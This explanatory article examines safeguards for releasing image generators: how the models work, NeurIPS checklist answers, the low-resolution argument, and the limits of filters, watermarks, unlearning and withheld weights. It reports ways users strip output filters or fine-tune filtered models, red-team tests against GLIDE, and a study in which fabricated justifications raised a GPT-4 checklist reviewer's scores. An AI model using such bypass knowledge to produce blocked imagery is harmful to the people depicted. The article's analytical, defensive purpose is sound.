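# Release safeguards for image generators and the argument that low-resolution training limits misuse

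## Image generators, resolution and what a release contains

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Researchers at universities and companies build these programs, describe them in papers and often post them for anyone to download. Some people who download a generator may use it for fraud, harassment or disinformation, so its developers have to decide what safeguards, meaning measures to limit misuse, to adopt at release. They can write a licence that forbids certain uses, give the program only to people who apply for it, build in a filter that blocks some pictures, watermark the output, or keep the program to themselves.

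Suppose a laboratory has trained an image generator on photographs with a resolution, or width and height, of 32 by 32 pixels. The release would consist mainly of a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The laboratory must decide whether to post the file without restriction, which would make the generator an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Its members may well accept the low-resolution argument that a generator trained on small images needs no safeguards because its output is too coarse to cause real harm.

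The decision is common, and machine-learning conferences now ask authors about safeguards. Models of this size are also common. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) trained generators at the chip maker NVIDIA on 32×32 and 64×64 images and posted their code and the trained models. Other researchers were still building on those models in 2026.

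### How a generator makes a picture

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Almost any random list looks like television static. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the aim of training as learning the underlying structure of the training images well enough to produce new ones that look realistic and vary as the real ones do. A training program shows the model a great many photographs and gradually adjusts the model's weights until it produces lists with the same regularities as those of the photographs. Two families of generator do this in different ways.

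A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores real and generated pictures for realness. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between the two sets of scores and the generator to narrow it. This process often fails because training diverges or because the generator produces only a narrow range of pictures that score well, which researchers call mode collapse. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a discriminator that scores each generated picture relative to a real one. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of picture, a generator trained this way produced all 1,000, while one trained with the conventional method and the same stabilising terms produced 693. After training,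 the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator makes each picture in a single pass.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes how diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. The program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε, at a chosen noise level t, to make a noisy picture xₜ. The network receives only xₜ and t and estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared error, ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the network with weights θ. After millions of these steps, the network can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of it.

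Repeated passes through the network take time. According to Huang and colleagues, an influential diffusion model from 2020 needed 1,000 passes to generate one CIFAR-10 picture. Karras and colleagues reduced this to 35 passes at 32×32 and 79 at 64×64, and a single graphics card of the time could then generate 26 of the 32×32 pictures per second.

How much the user controls the result depends on what else the network received in training. An unconditional model takes only random numbers, so the user can't choose what the picture shows. A class-conditional model lets the user choose only a category from a fixed list, such as "truck". Dhariwal and Nichol feed the category into every block of the network together with the noise level, so that it influences each step of the denoising. They also describe classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier, trained to recognise categories in noisy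 pictures, steers every step towards the chosen category. A single number sets the strength of the guidance, and raising it makes the pictures better examples of their category but less varied.

A text-conditioned model generates images from written descriptions. It is trained on pictures paired with text, and Shirvani counts the huge supply of such pairs on social media and the wider internet among the main causes of the field's progress. Users can name people, places and actions and combine them in ways that no list of categories provides for, whereas a ten-category model only lets them pick a category, such as trucks, and generate more images of it from new random numbers.

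Named people matter because of deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images or videos that show a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Huang and colleagues mention personalised deepfakes as a direct harm that generative models can cause, especially models of people. They separately mention the spread of disinformation, with fake influencers as their example. An invented influencer deceives an audience without depicting a real person, so it is not a deepfake in the sense used here.

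### The datasets and the arithmetic of pixels

Much research on small generators uses the same few collections of photographs. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has the smallest pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs at 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly into ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Most people know CIFAR-10 as a test for object recognition programs, but according to the University of California, Irvine, which hosts a description of it, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models.

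ImageNet is larger and far more varied. Its most widely used part has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to ImageNet. The originals come in many sizes and have to be shrunk for low-resolution training. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) published versions at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 that keep every class and every image. They compared six ways of shrinking a picture and found little difference between five of them. For their main experiments they chose the "box" method, which averages the original pixels that fall within each new one. Their procedure squeezes the whole photograph into a square, which makes the contents of a wide picture look too narrow. Höppe, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Closed-Form Couplings for Few-Step Generation*, cite the 2017 method but cut a square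 from the middle of each photograph before averaging. "ImageNet 64×64" can therefore refer to at least two slightly different sets of pictures.

Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, contains only faces. NVIDIA's *ffhq dataset* page describes 70,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, automatically aligned and cropped to 1024×1024 pixels. NVIDIA also supplies 128×128 thumbnails, which researchers can shrink to 64×64. The same faces therefore appear in the literature at both low and high resolution.

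A square picture r pixels wide, with three numbers per pixel, holds 3r² numbers, so doubling its width and height quadruples the count. A 32×32 picture holds 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10's binary files store each number in one byte, so one picture takes up about as much space as a page of plain text.

| Training set | Images | What they show | Size in pixels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
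| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 classes | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 1,281,167 | 1,000 classes | 64×64 | 12,288 |
| FFHQ, reduced | 70,000 | faces | 64×64 | 12,288 |
| FFHQ, full size | 70,000 | faces | 1024×1024 | 3,145,728 |

A 1024-pixel picture holds 256 times as many numbers as a 64-pixel one and 1,024 times as many as a picture from CIFAR-10.

### Why researchers train on small pictures

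The most obvious reason to train at low resolution is that it takes less computation. In 2017, when training a strong ImageNet classifier typically took several months on a graphics card, Chrabaszcz and colleagues offered their reduced versions of the dataset as a way to run experiments with up to 100 times less computation. One of their classifiers trained for about five days on 32×32 pictures, while an equally wide but somewhat deeper one needed 22 days at 64×64. Image generators also take longer to train at higher resolution. *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows* (2025) reports about 72 hours on one card for each model of CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32. Each model of FFHQ faces at 64×64 took about a week on the same machine, with half as many training steps. Each step at 64×64 therefore took between four and five times as long, for four times the pixels.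 The researchers had already halved the width of the face thumbnails to save time.

Many newer image generators cut a picture into square patches and compare every patch with every other, which is called self-attention. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alleviating Distortion in Image Generation via Multi-Resolution Diffusion Models* that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of patches. If the patches stay the same size, doubling a picture's width and height produces four times as many patches and requires sixteen times as many comparisons. Larger patches reduce the computation but lose fine detail.

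The other reason to train at low resolution is to judge a new method against older ones on the same data. Huang and colleagues had already trained their GAN on faces at 256×256, and they made a 64×64 version specifically to compare it with the diffusion model of Karras and colleagues.

The usual yardstick for such comparisons is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a score of how closely generated images match real ones as a group; lower is better. To compute it, researchers pass a large batch of generated pictures and a large batch of real ones through Inception, an image classifier, and record the network's internal description of each picture as a list of numbers. They then summarise each batch by its average μ and its covariance Σ, which captures how the numbers vary together, and measure the gap:

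FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Karras and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 50,000 generated pictures and all the available real ones, and reported 1.79 for their class-conditional CIFAR-10 model. They reached 2.39 on faces at 64×64, which Huang and colleagues improved to 1.95.

FID does not measure the quality of single pictures or account for what they depict. The real batch is often the training set, so a program that returned its training pictures would score close to zero. Dhariwal and Nichol consider the common metrics a good but imperfect match for human judgement, and Huang and colleagues warn that a GAN with an ImageNet classifier built into its discriminator can get a lower FID without its images looking any better to people. Höppe and colleagues note that FIDs cannot be compared directly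 across resolutions. A score of 2 at 32×32 does not show how well the same method would do at 1024×1024.

### Method, code and weights

Releasing a model can mean publishing its method, its code, its weights or some combination of these. The method is the idea, which the paper explains in words and formulas. The code implements the method for training, generating pictures or both. The weights are the result of running the training code on a particular dataset. Karras and colleagues released all three at once, but a laboratory can also publish a paper alone, or a paper with code.

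A reader who has only the paper must write the program, find training images and pay for the computing, but can train the model on images of any subject and, with enough computing power, any size. If the code is released, the reader doesn't have to write the program but still has to train the model. If the trained weights are released, the reader can run the model immediately on modest equipment, without the training images, but it can generate only what it learned to generate, at the size it was trained on.

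Once weights are posted, other people can also build on them. Karras and colleagues took an ImageNet 64×64 model that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained and improved its FID from 2.07 to 1.55 by changing only the procedure for removing noise. Others have since reused the models that Karras and colleagues posted. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them unchanged in its experiments. *Spectral Regularization for Diffusion Models* (2026) fine-tunes (trains further) eight of the posted files. In *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), further training turned the posted face model, which needed 79 passes per picture, into one that needs a single pass and has an FID of 0.85.

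Safeguards act on these parts differently. A licence can set terms for files of code or weights, and an application form can control who gets them, but neither lets a laboratory control an idea it has published. A filter in the code does little once the weights are out, because anyone who has them can run them with other code. Withholding the weights keeps a finished model out of circulation, but how much that achieves depends on how hard it is to train another. For CIFAR-10, where the code and the pictures are both public, the timings above suggest that training another would take about three days on one graphics card.

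## How authors answer the conference question about safeguards

A laboratory that wants to publish a paper about its 32×32 generator may have to state its decision on safeguards in writing, because NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, requires this of everyone who submits a paper to its main programme. Conferences matter more in computer science than in most fields. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a primary venue for publication, with reviewers who judge whole manuscripts and not just abstracts. NeurIPS's requirement therefore applies to many of the people who build image generators.

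Authors answer the safeguards question in the paper checklist, a form of sixteen questions that follows the references. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its current template that it will reject any paper without the checklist. The organisers publish the final answers with the paper, so anyone can look up why a generator's makers added no safeguards.

### From impact statements to a checklist

The checklist grew out of the broader-impact statements that authors wrote for the 2020 conference, where a workshop also discussed the subject. A year later the organisers turned the request into a form, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), which required all authors to state whether they had discussed any negative effects their work might have on society. NeurIPS (2022) published longer guidance for the next round, and its examples of harm included disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. It mentioned the gated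 release of models (release only to people who meet some condition) only as one way to reduce a harm that authors had already identified. The form had no separate question about safeguards.

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). In the current text of the Code, in the *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control their use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get the model. By 2024 the checklist had a question specifically about safeguards, the eleventh of the fifteen that Goldberg and colleagues reproduce from that year's form.

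Under the Code, every released model or dataset should also have a licence that states its intended use and limitations, whatever its risk. A licence for a high-risk model therefore goes beyond this general standard only if its terms address the model's particular risk.

### The question and the permitted answers

NeurIPS requires authors to state whether their paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". Its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets (material copied automatically from websites).

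The wording can be read in two ways. If every image generator counts as high-risk, a laboratory whose model generates 32×32 pictures in ten categories has to describe its safeguards or explain why it has none. If the question covers only image generators that are in fact high-risk, each laboratory decides for itself whether its model is one of them. NeurIPS gives no threshold of resolution, model size or realism for deciding this. Its guidance on a separate question, about the limitations of the work, does mention that a face-recognition program may perform poorly on low-resolution images. Low resolution is a weakness to disclose in that case, whereas laboratories that rely on the low-resolution argument present it as a reason to worry less about misuse.

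NeurIPS lets authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", with a justification of one or two sentences. Authors who answer "Yes" must point to the relevant section of the paper. "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk of misuse, so it is a claim about the model and what people could do with it. "No" means only that the paper describes no safeguards, so authors can also give it for a risky model if they couldn't find a workable safeguard. NeurIPS generally prefers "Yes", but it accepts "No" with a proper justification and does not generally treat "No" or "N/A" as grounds for rejection.

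The guidance on safeguards is also lenient. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters for high-risk models, but acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that "many papers do not require this". It asks authors for a good-faith effort. A laboratory with a small generator can therefore answer "N/A" without breaking any rule, with one or two sentences of justification as the only support for its decision.

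Other parts of the form encourage openness. Authors must give others some reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, and NeurIPS lists releasing a trained model as one acceptable way. Under the Code, researchers who release their work should also make weights and settings accessible for outside scrutiny. Openness need not conflict with safeguards, because NeurIPS accepts access limited to registered users for closed models. But posting the weights for anyone to download is the easiest way to answer the reproducibility question, and authors who have done so have a motive to conclude that their model needs no safeguards.

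### Better generators and generic algorithms

The most relevant advice for image generators comes under the preceding question, on broader impacts. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application in view, but says authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. In the organisers' examples, authors who improve the quality of generative models may legitimately note that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation, but authors who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not note that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

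An optimisation algorithm leads to deepfakes less directly than a better image generator does. The algorithm speeds up the training of networks that translate, diagnose, recommend or draw, so deepfakes are one remote result among many. A better image generator produces the kind of images deepfakes are made of.

Research on small generators has features of both cases. A lower FID on CIFAR-10 is an improvement in the quality of a generative model, and NeurIPS makes no exception for 32×32 images. But many of these papers present a general training or sampling method and use small images only because testing on them takes little compute, which brings the work closer to the generic algorithm. Authors could defensibly describe the same result either way, and their choice determines whether they need to mention deepfakes.

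NeurIPS has softened this advice slightly since 2022, when it reminded authors that foundational research can still affect society and asked them to point out any direct path to harm, even one not specific to their work. The 2026 form omits both remarks.

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) explains why the line is hard to draw. Most papers concern general-purpose methods, whereas ethical problems are easier to see in finished applications. Effects on the world also often come from the accumulated progress of many papers, which makes them difficult to attribute to any one paper. This is fair, but it creates a problem for a form that authors fill in one paper at a time. If thirty papers each make generated faces a little more convincing, all thirty teams can truthfully write that their own contribution made little difference.

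The same guidelines suggest that when a method's test application is incidental, authors should replace a potentially harmful application with a harmless one and still mention the possible misuse. The organisers give the deliberately extreme example of classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. Someone who has invented a general way of training generators could likewise test it on birds or bedrooms, and would then have no face generator to release.

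### What reviewers do with the answers

Reviewers use the checklist as one factor in their assessment. In the *Handbook*, NeurIPS reminds them that authors deserve credit for being open about possible harm. A reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the paper's reviews, can flag a suspected breach of the Code of Ethics. The conference then sends the paper to a separate committee of ethics reviewers.

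Under NeurIPS's 2024 instructions, ethics reviewers start from the concern that someone has flagged, rather than working through the checklist and marking it. They decide whether the concern is valid, look for others, and judge whether the authors have done enough about them. Deepfakes are among the examples in the instructions. The authors need not have removed the risk completely, and the ethics reviewer may find that there was no problem. Each ethics reviewer took on up to five papers that year, and those assigned to the main track had about twelve days.

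Ethics reviewers write comments and may recommend further precautions, and the authors can reply, but the reviewers cannot reject a paper. Only the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, and they reserve that for extreme cases. In 2024 the conference published an ethics review only if the authors wanted it to, so an outsider could read a team's answer about safeguards without learning whether anyone had challenged it.

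In practice, a safeguards answer gets close attention only when someone flags the paper, and a reviewer who sees low-resolution images of trucks and frogs has little reason to flag it.

Goldberg and colleagues offer some evidence on the value of checklist answers. At the 2024 conference they gave authors an assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. For each question, the assistant received the authors' answer, their justification and the text of the paper, and returned comments with a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it. More than 70% of those who answered the survey afterwards found it useful, though 20 of the 52 who described problems complained of inaccuracy and 14 found it too strict. In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper twice, and they tended to write much longer justifications the second time.

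The researchers then tried to fool their own assistant. Authors could raise their scores with justifications that an AI had rewritten, including fabricated ones. The experiment covered the whole form rather than the safeguards question in particular, and a human reviewer may be harder to deceive than GPT-4. Still, careful wording does not make a model safer, so a reader who wants to know whether a generator needs safeguards has to examine the reason itself.

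### The reasons authors give

Researchers give several reasons in recent image generation papers for having no safeguards. The simplest is to state that there is no risk. One team that filled in the 2026 form had found a way to make diffusion models generate an image in a single pass. It answered "N/A" on safeguards and justified this by repeating the guideline's phrase about the paper posing no such risks. Elsewhere in the paper, the team acknowledged that people might misuse faster generation for deepfakes. Its experiments went well beyond small images and included a text-conditioned model. Such a statement gives readers nothing to check, and a team could equally make it about a model that generates 32×32 images of trucks.

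Another team answered "N/A" because it was releasing no new models or datasets. It had trained small control networks that adjust how an existing diffusion model removes noise, and had tested them on models that Karras and colleagues had already posted. This reason is more substantial, since nobody can misuse unreleased weights, but it applies only to the weights. The team planned to publish its code, and the paper described the method, which anyone could apply to a different model.

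Some authors cite licences and terms of use. One team, which tested a new image generation method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 256×256, also answered "N/A". It said that it was not releasing a new scraped dataset or running an online service, and that any later release of code or weights would follow the licences and usage terms of the material it had built on. How much protection this provides depends on those terms. The team answered "Yes" to the question about broader impacts, named disinformation as a risk, and mentioned detection and watermarking as possible remedies for future work.

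None of these teams promised a safety filter, although NeurIPS lists filters as an option. A filter would make little sense for a generator that can produce only ten kinds of object.

The remaining reason is that a release may add little to the danger if stronger models already exist or anyone can train an equivalent one. Policy researchers call the harm that a release adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk. An argument from marginal risk can therefore succeed even when the model could plainly do harm.

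### Larger models exist: the R3GAN answer

Huang and colleagues answered "No" on safeguards for R3GAN, their simplified GAN, and gave an unusually full justification. They wrote that there was no new data and that much larger models produce higher-fidelity images. Training GANs of this kind is not prohibitively expensive, and hobbyists often do it. They therefore considered it "doubtful that these models will unlock any new capabilities" for misuse.

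Their reasoning would have suited "N/A" at least as well, since they denied that the models posed a significant new risk. They could also have given the reason about weights, because when they submitted the paper they reported no new assets and had not yet posted their code, which they aimed to release by publication. Teams evidently choose between "No" and "N/A" inconsistently, so anyone who counted the answers without reading the justifications would learn little about what the authors believed.

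They do not cite low resolution as a reason, and it would not have applied to all their work, which included faces at 256×256, with 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. Their model reached an FID of 2.75 on those faces, better than the 3.78 of StyleGAN2, an earlier face generator of about the same capacity. Under NeurIPS's distinction, this is an improvement in the quality of a generative model, so the possible link to deepfakes is worth mentioning.

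Huang and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question on broader impacts. They described their contribution as a basic method with no specific application, but accepted that generating faces has a significant impact and gave deepfakes as an example. They said they had used a database of faces because it was the norm in their community.

The arguments that other generators have higher fidelity and that training is cheap both concern the alternatives open to someone who wants to misuse a generator, and neither depends on what R3GAN can generate. A team could write the same two sentences about a generator of 32×32 trucks or 1024×1024 faces, as long as better generators were already available.

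### Models that are too small: the ETH Zürich answer

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, an ETH Zürich paper that appeared at a workshop of the 2025 conference, comes closer to the low-resolution argument in its wording. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) studied when detectors, which classify images as real or generated, have the most trouble. They trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 datasets, all at 32×32 pixels, and in a further experiment generated medical images at up to 128×128. They answered "NA" to the question about safeguards and left the justification blank.

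Their remark about size is in the answer on broader impacts, which was also "NA". They wrote that the work had no direct impacts and that "the model sizes are too small for general usage of deep fakes". In machine learning, model size normally means the number of weights, not the size of the pictures the model draws. The R3GAN face generator has only about 23 million weights and draws at 256×256. Small models and small pictures often go together because both save computation, and most of the generators in the ETH Zürich study were small in both senses. But the authors gave model size as their reason, and their answer should not be read as an argument about resolution.

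The word "general" also limits their claim. A model that is useless for deepfakes in general might still serve some narrower purpose, and they do not discuss whether theirs could. Their datasets include handwritten digits, street-view house numbers and medical images, and one, FER-2013, consists of photographs of human facial expressions.

It is also odd for a paper on this subject to report no impact on society, good or bad, when its introduction cites losses of hundreds of millions from deepfake attacks and describes an urgent need for reliable detection. Both people who build detectors and people who want to evade them would be interested in when detectors fail. Aczel and colleagues addressed the direct use of their generators but not the use of their findings, which may well matter more.

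### The low-resolution argument as a set of premises

None of the five teams gave the resolution of its pictures as a reason for having no safeguards. The low-resolution argument is therefore a reconstruction. It sets out what a laboratory would have to believe in order to answer "N/A" for a generator on the ground that its pictures are small. "The images are only 32×32" is not enough by itself, because it describes the output and leaves out everything that people might do with the output, the weights or the method. To reach the conclusion that the release needs no safeguards, the laboratory needs some or all of these premises:

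1. The output is too coarse to deceive anyone. People who see it will not take it for a photograph of a real event or a particular person, and neither will the automatic systems that someone might want to fool.
2. Nobody can enlarge the output into something harmful. If another program can turn a 64×64 face into a convincing large one, the size at which the generator stops is not the size that matters.
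3. The content is harmless. The training set holds nothing that could hurt anyone if the model reproduced it, and users cannot ask the model for anything dangerous.
4. The method does not carry the risk elsewhere. A technique that the laboratory tested on small pictures will not make larger and more capable generators more dangerous.
5. The release adds nothing to existing tools. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could already do the same thing, or something worse, with a program that is available today.

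Only the first premise is directly about resolution, and the second addresses an obvious objection to it. The third is needed because some images cause harm without deceiving anyone. For example, a recognisable copy of a private photograph can hurt the person in it. The fourth is more about the paper than the weights, so a laboratory that publishes its method but not its weights still relies on it.

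Together, the first four premises support the claim that the release can do no significant harm, which fails if any one of them is seriously wrong. The fifth is enough on its own, because a release that adds nothing to what people can already do makes the world no more dangerous, however realistic its pictures are. Huang and colleagues relied on the fifth. Aczel and colleagues made the first kind of argument, but based it on the size of the model rather than the size of the picture.

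## Safeguards that can accompany released weights

The low-resolution argument matters only if safeguards would otherwise do some good. A laboratory that considers its image generator risky can choose from seven main safeguards. Several work well on the laboratory's own servers, where it controls every step between a user's request and the finished image. Once the laboratory releases the weights, the user controls those steps, and some safeguards lose most of their effect.

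| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who must cooperate | Cost to the authors | What remains on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage licence | The user's conduct | The user | Very little, unless they enforce it | Legal terms, but no technical barrier |
| Gated download | Who receives the file | Every recipient, by not passing it on | Time spent checking applicants | Nothing, once a copy leaks |
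| Filtered training data | What the model learns | The user, by not retraining the model | Labelling, computing and lost abilities | Gaps in the model, until someone fine-tunes it |
| Output filter | Finished pictures | The user, by leaving it on | A classifier and some wrongly blocked pictures | Nothing, if the user removes it |
| Watermark | Finished pictures | The user, and whoever looks for the mark | Engineering and perhaps some image quality | The mark, if the user leaves it in place |
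| Detector | Pictures in circulation | Platforms and viewers who run it | Training and updating a classifier | It runs elsewhere, so the user can't switch it off |
| Withholding the weights | The file itself | Everyone who has a copy | Less outside scrutiny and follow-up research | No file, though the published method remains |

### Licences and gated downloads

A licence gives authors grounds to complain about a user or to ask a website to take down a copy. It influences companies and researchers most, because they have reputations to lose, and has the least influence over an anonymous person who already intends to break the law. A gated download can keep that person out only until an approved recipient reposts the file.

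Liu and colleagues name deepfakes as a primary concern for DiMR, their generator designed to reduce image distortion, and call for strict access controls and usage policies when such models are released. They do not specify terms of use or a procedure for vetting applicants. They apply the same warning to all their models, from 64×64 to 512×512, although every one is class-conditional and generates images from ImageNet categories such as "husky" or "volcano". They do not explain how someone could use such a model to make a deepfake of a particular person, so readers learn little about the risk from this general warning.

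### Filtering the training data

OpenAI tried a more substantial safeguard in December 2021. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe a text-conditioned model with 3.5 billion weights that generated 64×64 images, which a second model enlarged to 256×256. They judged that releasing it without safeguards would significantly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes. They withheld it and released a separate model with 300 million weights, trained on several hundred million images from which they had tried to remove all pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols.

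To build the filter for people, the team labelled several thousand random images by hand. They passed three crops of each image through CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal representations. They set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of images containing people. They then checked another 1,024 images and found none that it had missed. The filter for hate symbols covered only the swastika and the Confederate flag, and the team thought that other hate symbols had probably stayed in the data.

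Nichol and colleagues then tried to defeat their own safeguard with adversarial prompts, but the filtered model never produced a recognisable person. It could still fill in an erased part of an existing photograph, so someone could use it to alter a real picture. When the team combined it with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model gave roughly the same quality when paired with a public ImageNet generator, so in this respect the release seems to have added little risk.

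Both the smaller size and the filtered data made the released model less capable. Scores from human judges imply that people would prefer the 3.5-billion-weight model to an unfiltered 300-million-weight one for photorealism about 65% of the time. Compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, the released model was worse at combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, and drew even a recycling symbol less faithfully. The team attributed the poorer symbols to the smaller dataset.

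More recent work is less encouraging about filtering training data to protect open-weight models. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing children from the training data would prevent people from generating abuse imagery. For ethical and legal reasons, they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse imagery. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

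The team measured protection by the number of attempts an attacker would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With simple prompts and models trained on filtered data, an attacker needed 9 or 12 attempts, depending on the dataset, to reach a 95% chance. Even at 12, more than one attempt in five succeeded. After the team fine-tuned the filtered models on pictures of children, an attacker needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model.

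Even a perfect filter would not have solved the problem. Creţu and colleagues simulated one by using an older version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight model, to try to generate Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that current filters for images of children give limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models.

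These results do not contradict OpenAI's tests, because Nichol and colleagues tested what users could get from their model as released, not what it could learn from new images. Creţu and colleagues accept that removing all people seems to prevent direct misuse, but point out that the resulting model is far less general than any existing commercial or open one. On one of the two datasets, their own narrower filter also made the model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had contained children.

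### Output filters and edited weights

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a way for large text-conditioned models to generate pictures in very few steps. In *Phased Consistency Models*, they answered "Yes" to the NeurIPS question about safeguards and wrote that image generators "naturally have a risk of generating harmful content". They promised that when they released the code and model, they would include safeguards in their pipeline, which is the program that takes the user's request, runs the model and returns the picture.

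Anyone with the weights can remove an output filter from the pipeline. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) calls this the main challenge for open-weight models. A filter in the released code can still spare ordinary users pictures they did not want, and it protects the customers of any website that runs the model with it on. But it does little to stop someone who wants the blocked pictures.

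Developers have therefore looked for ways to change the weights themselves. In concept unlearning, they train a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never learned a particular concept. CivitAI, a website where people share image models, uses a form of this in its own online generator to prevent child abuse imagery. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider the technique promising but cite numerous studies that found weaknesses in it as a safeguard for open-weight models.

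*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports how five open models responded to harmful requests. Some had built-in safety mechanisms, and others were community versions that bypassed such restrictions. Human raters reviewed 1,500 of the images and found harmful content in 89.2% of those prompted for gore and 47.6% of those prompted for sexually explicit content. These figures combine protected and unprotected models, so they don't isolate the effect of the safety mechanisms, but the high rate for gore suggests that the mechanisms blocked little of it.

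### Watermarks and detectors

Watermarks and detectors help people recognise a generated picture after it is made, but they do not prevent anyone from making a harmful one. They are useful against deception but do much less for someone whose intimate image is spreading, because people can humiliate the victim with a picture that everyone knows is fake.

A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in a picture. If the release code adds it after the picture is generated, users can remove that step, as they can with an output filter. A developer can instead train the model to put the signal in everything it generates. This makes the watermark harder to avoid, but fine-tuning the model or editing the picture can still remove it. Either way, the watermark is only useful if platforms check for it, and a picture without one is not necessarily real.

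Newspapers, platforms and researchers can run a detector on any picture they receive, without the cooperation of the person who generated it. A detector is also fairly easy for a laboratory that has trained a generator to make, because the laboratory already has real pictures and can produce as many generated ones as it likes. However, the detector may miss pictures that people have cropped, compressed or resized, and one trained on the original model's output may miss pictures from a fine-tuned version. Publishing the detector also lets people test their fakes against it before posting them.

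### Withholding the weights

In 2022 Google published a paper on Imagen, a text-to-image model whose first stage generated 64×64 pictures, but decided not to release the code or a public demonstration. Google named harassment and misinformation among the possible misuses, but much of its explanation concerned the training data. About 400 million of Imagen's roughly 860 million pairs of images and text came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's preliminary tests found that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew people in different professions. Human judges also found its pictures of people less convincing than its other pictures.

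Google acknowledged that keeping Imagen private prevented outside researchers from auditing it, and planned to look for a form of release that would balance the value of such audits against the risks of unrestricted access. Withholding the weights is the only one of the seven safeguards that keeps them off other people's machines altogether, but it does not prevent another laboratory from training a similar model. The open-weight Stable Diffusion came out a few months after Google announced Imagen.

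GLIDE and Imagen do not support the idea that a 64×64 generator is safe to release because of its low resolution. Both systems first generated images at 64×64, and their developers withheld the whole system. The comparison with a 64×64 generator alone is limited, because both systems also used further models to enlarge the images and accepted free-form text prompts.

### Screening what other people build

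Once a model is public, much of the risk comes from versions that other people make. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a small add-on file that specialises an existing model at a fraction of the usual cost of fine-tuning. Websites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face host these files, so they may be able to stop a harmful one before it spreads. The usual way to test a file is to request harmful images and inspect the output, but for child sexual abuse material the test itself would be illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the tester's purpose.

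Suriyakumar and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, developed a test that generates no pictures. They call it Gaussian probing. It feeds random noise to the model with the add-on attached and records the activity inside the network during several denoising steps. If H(Δ; ν) is the average activity that add-on Δ produces from noise sample ν, the add-on's signature is the average over m samples:

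Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ H(Δ; νⱼ)

A classifier trained on the signatures of known harmless and harmful add-ons predicts whether a new one is harmful. The procedure uses no text prompt and never turns the network's internal activity into an image.

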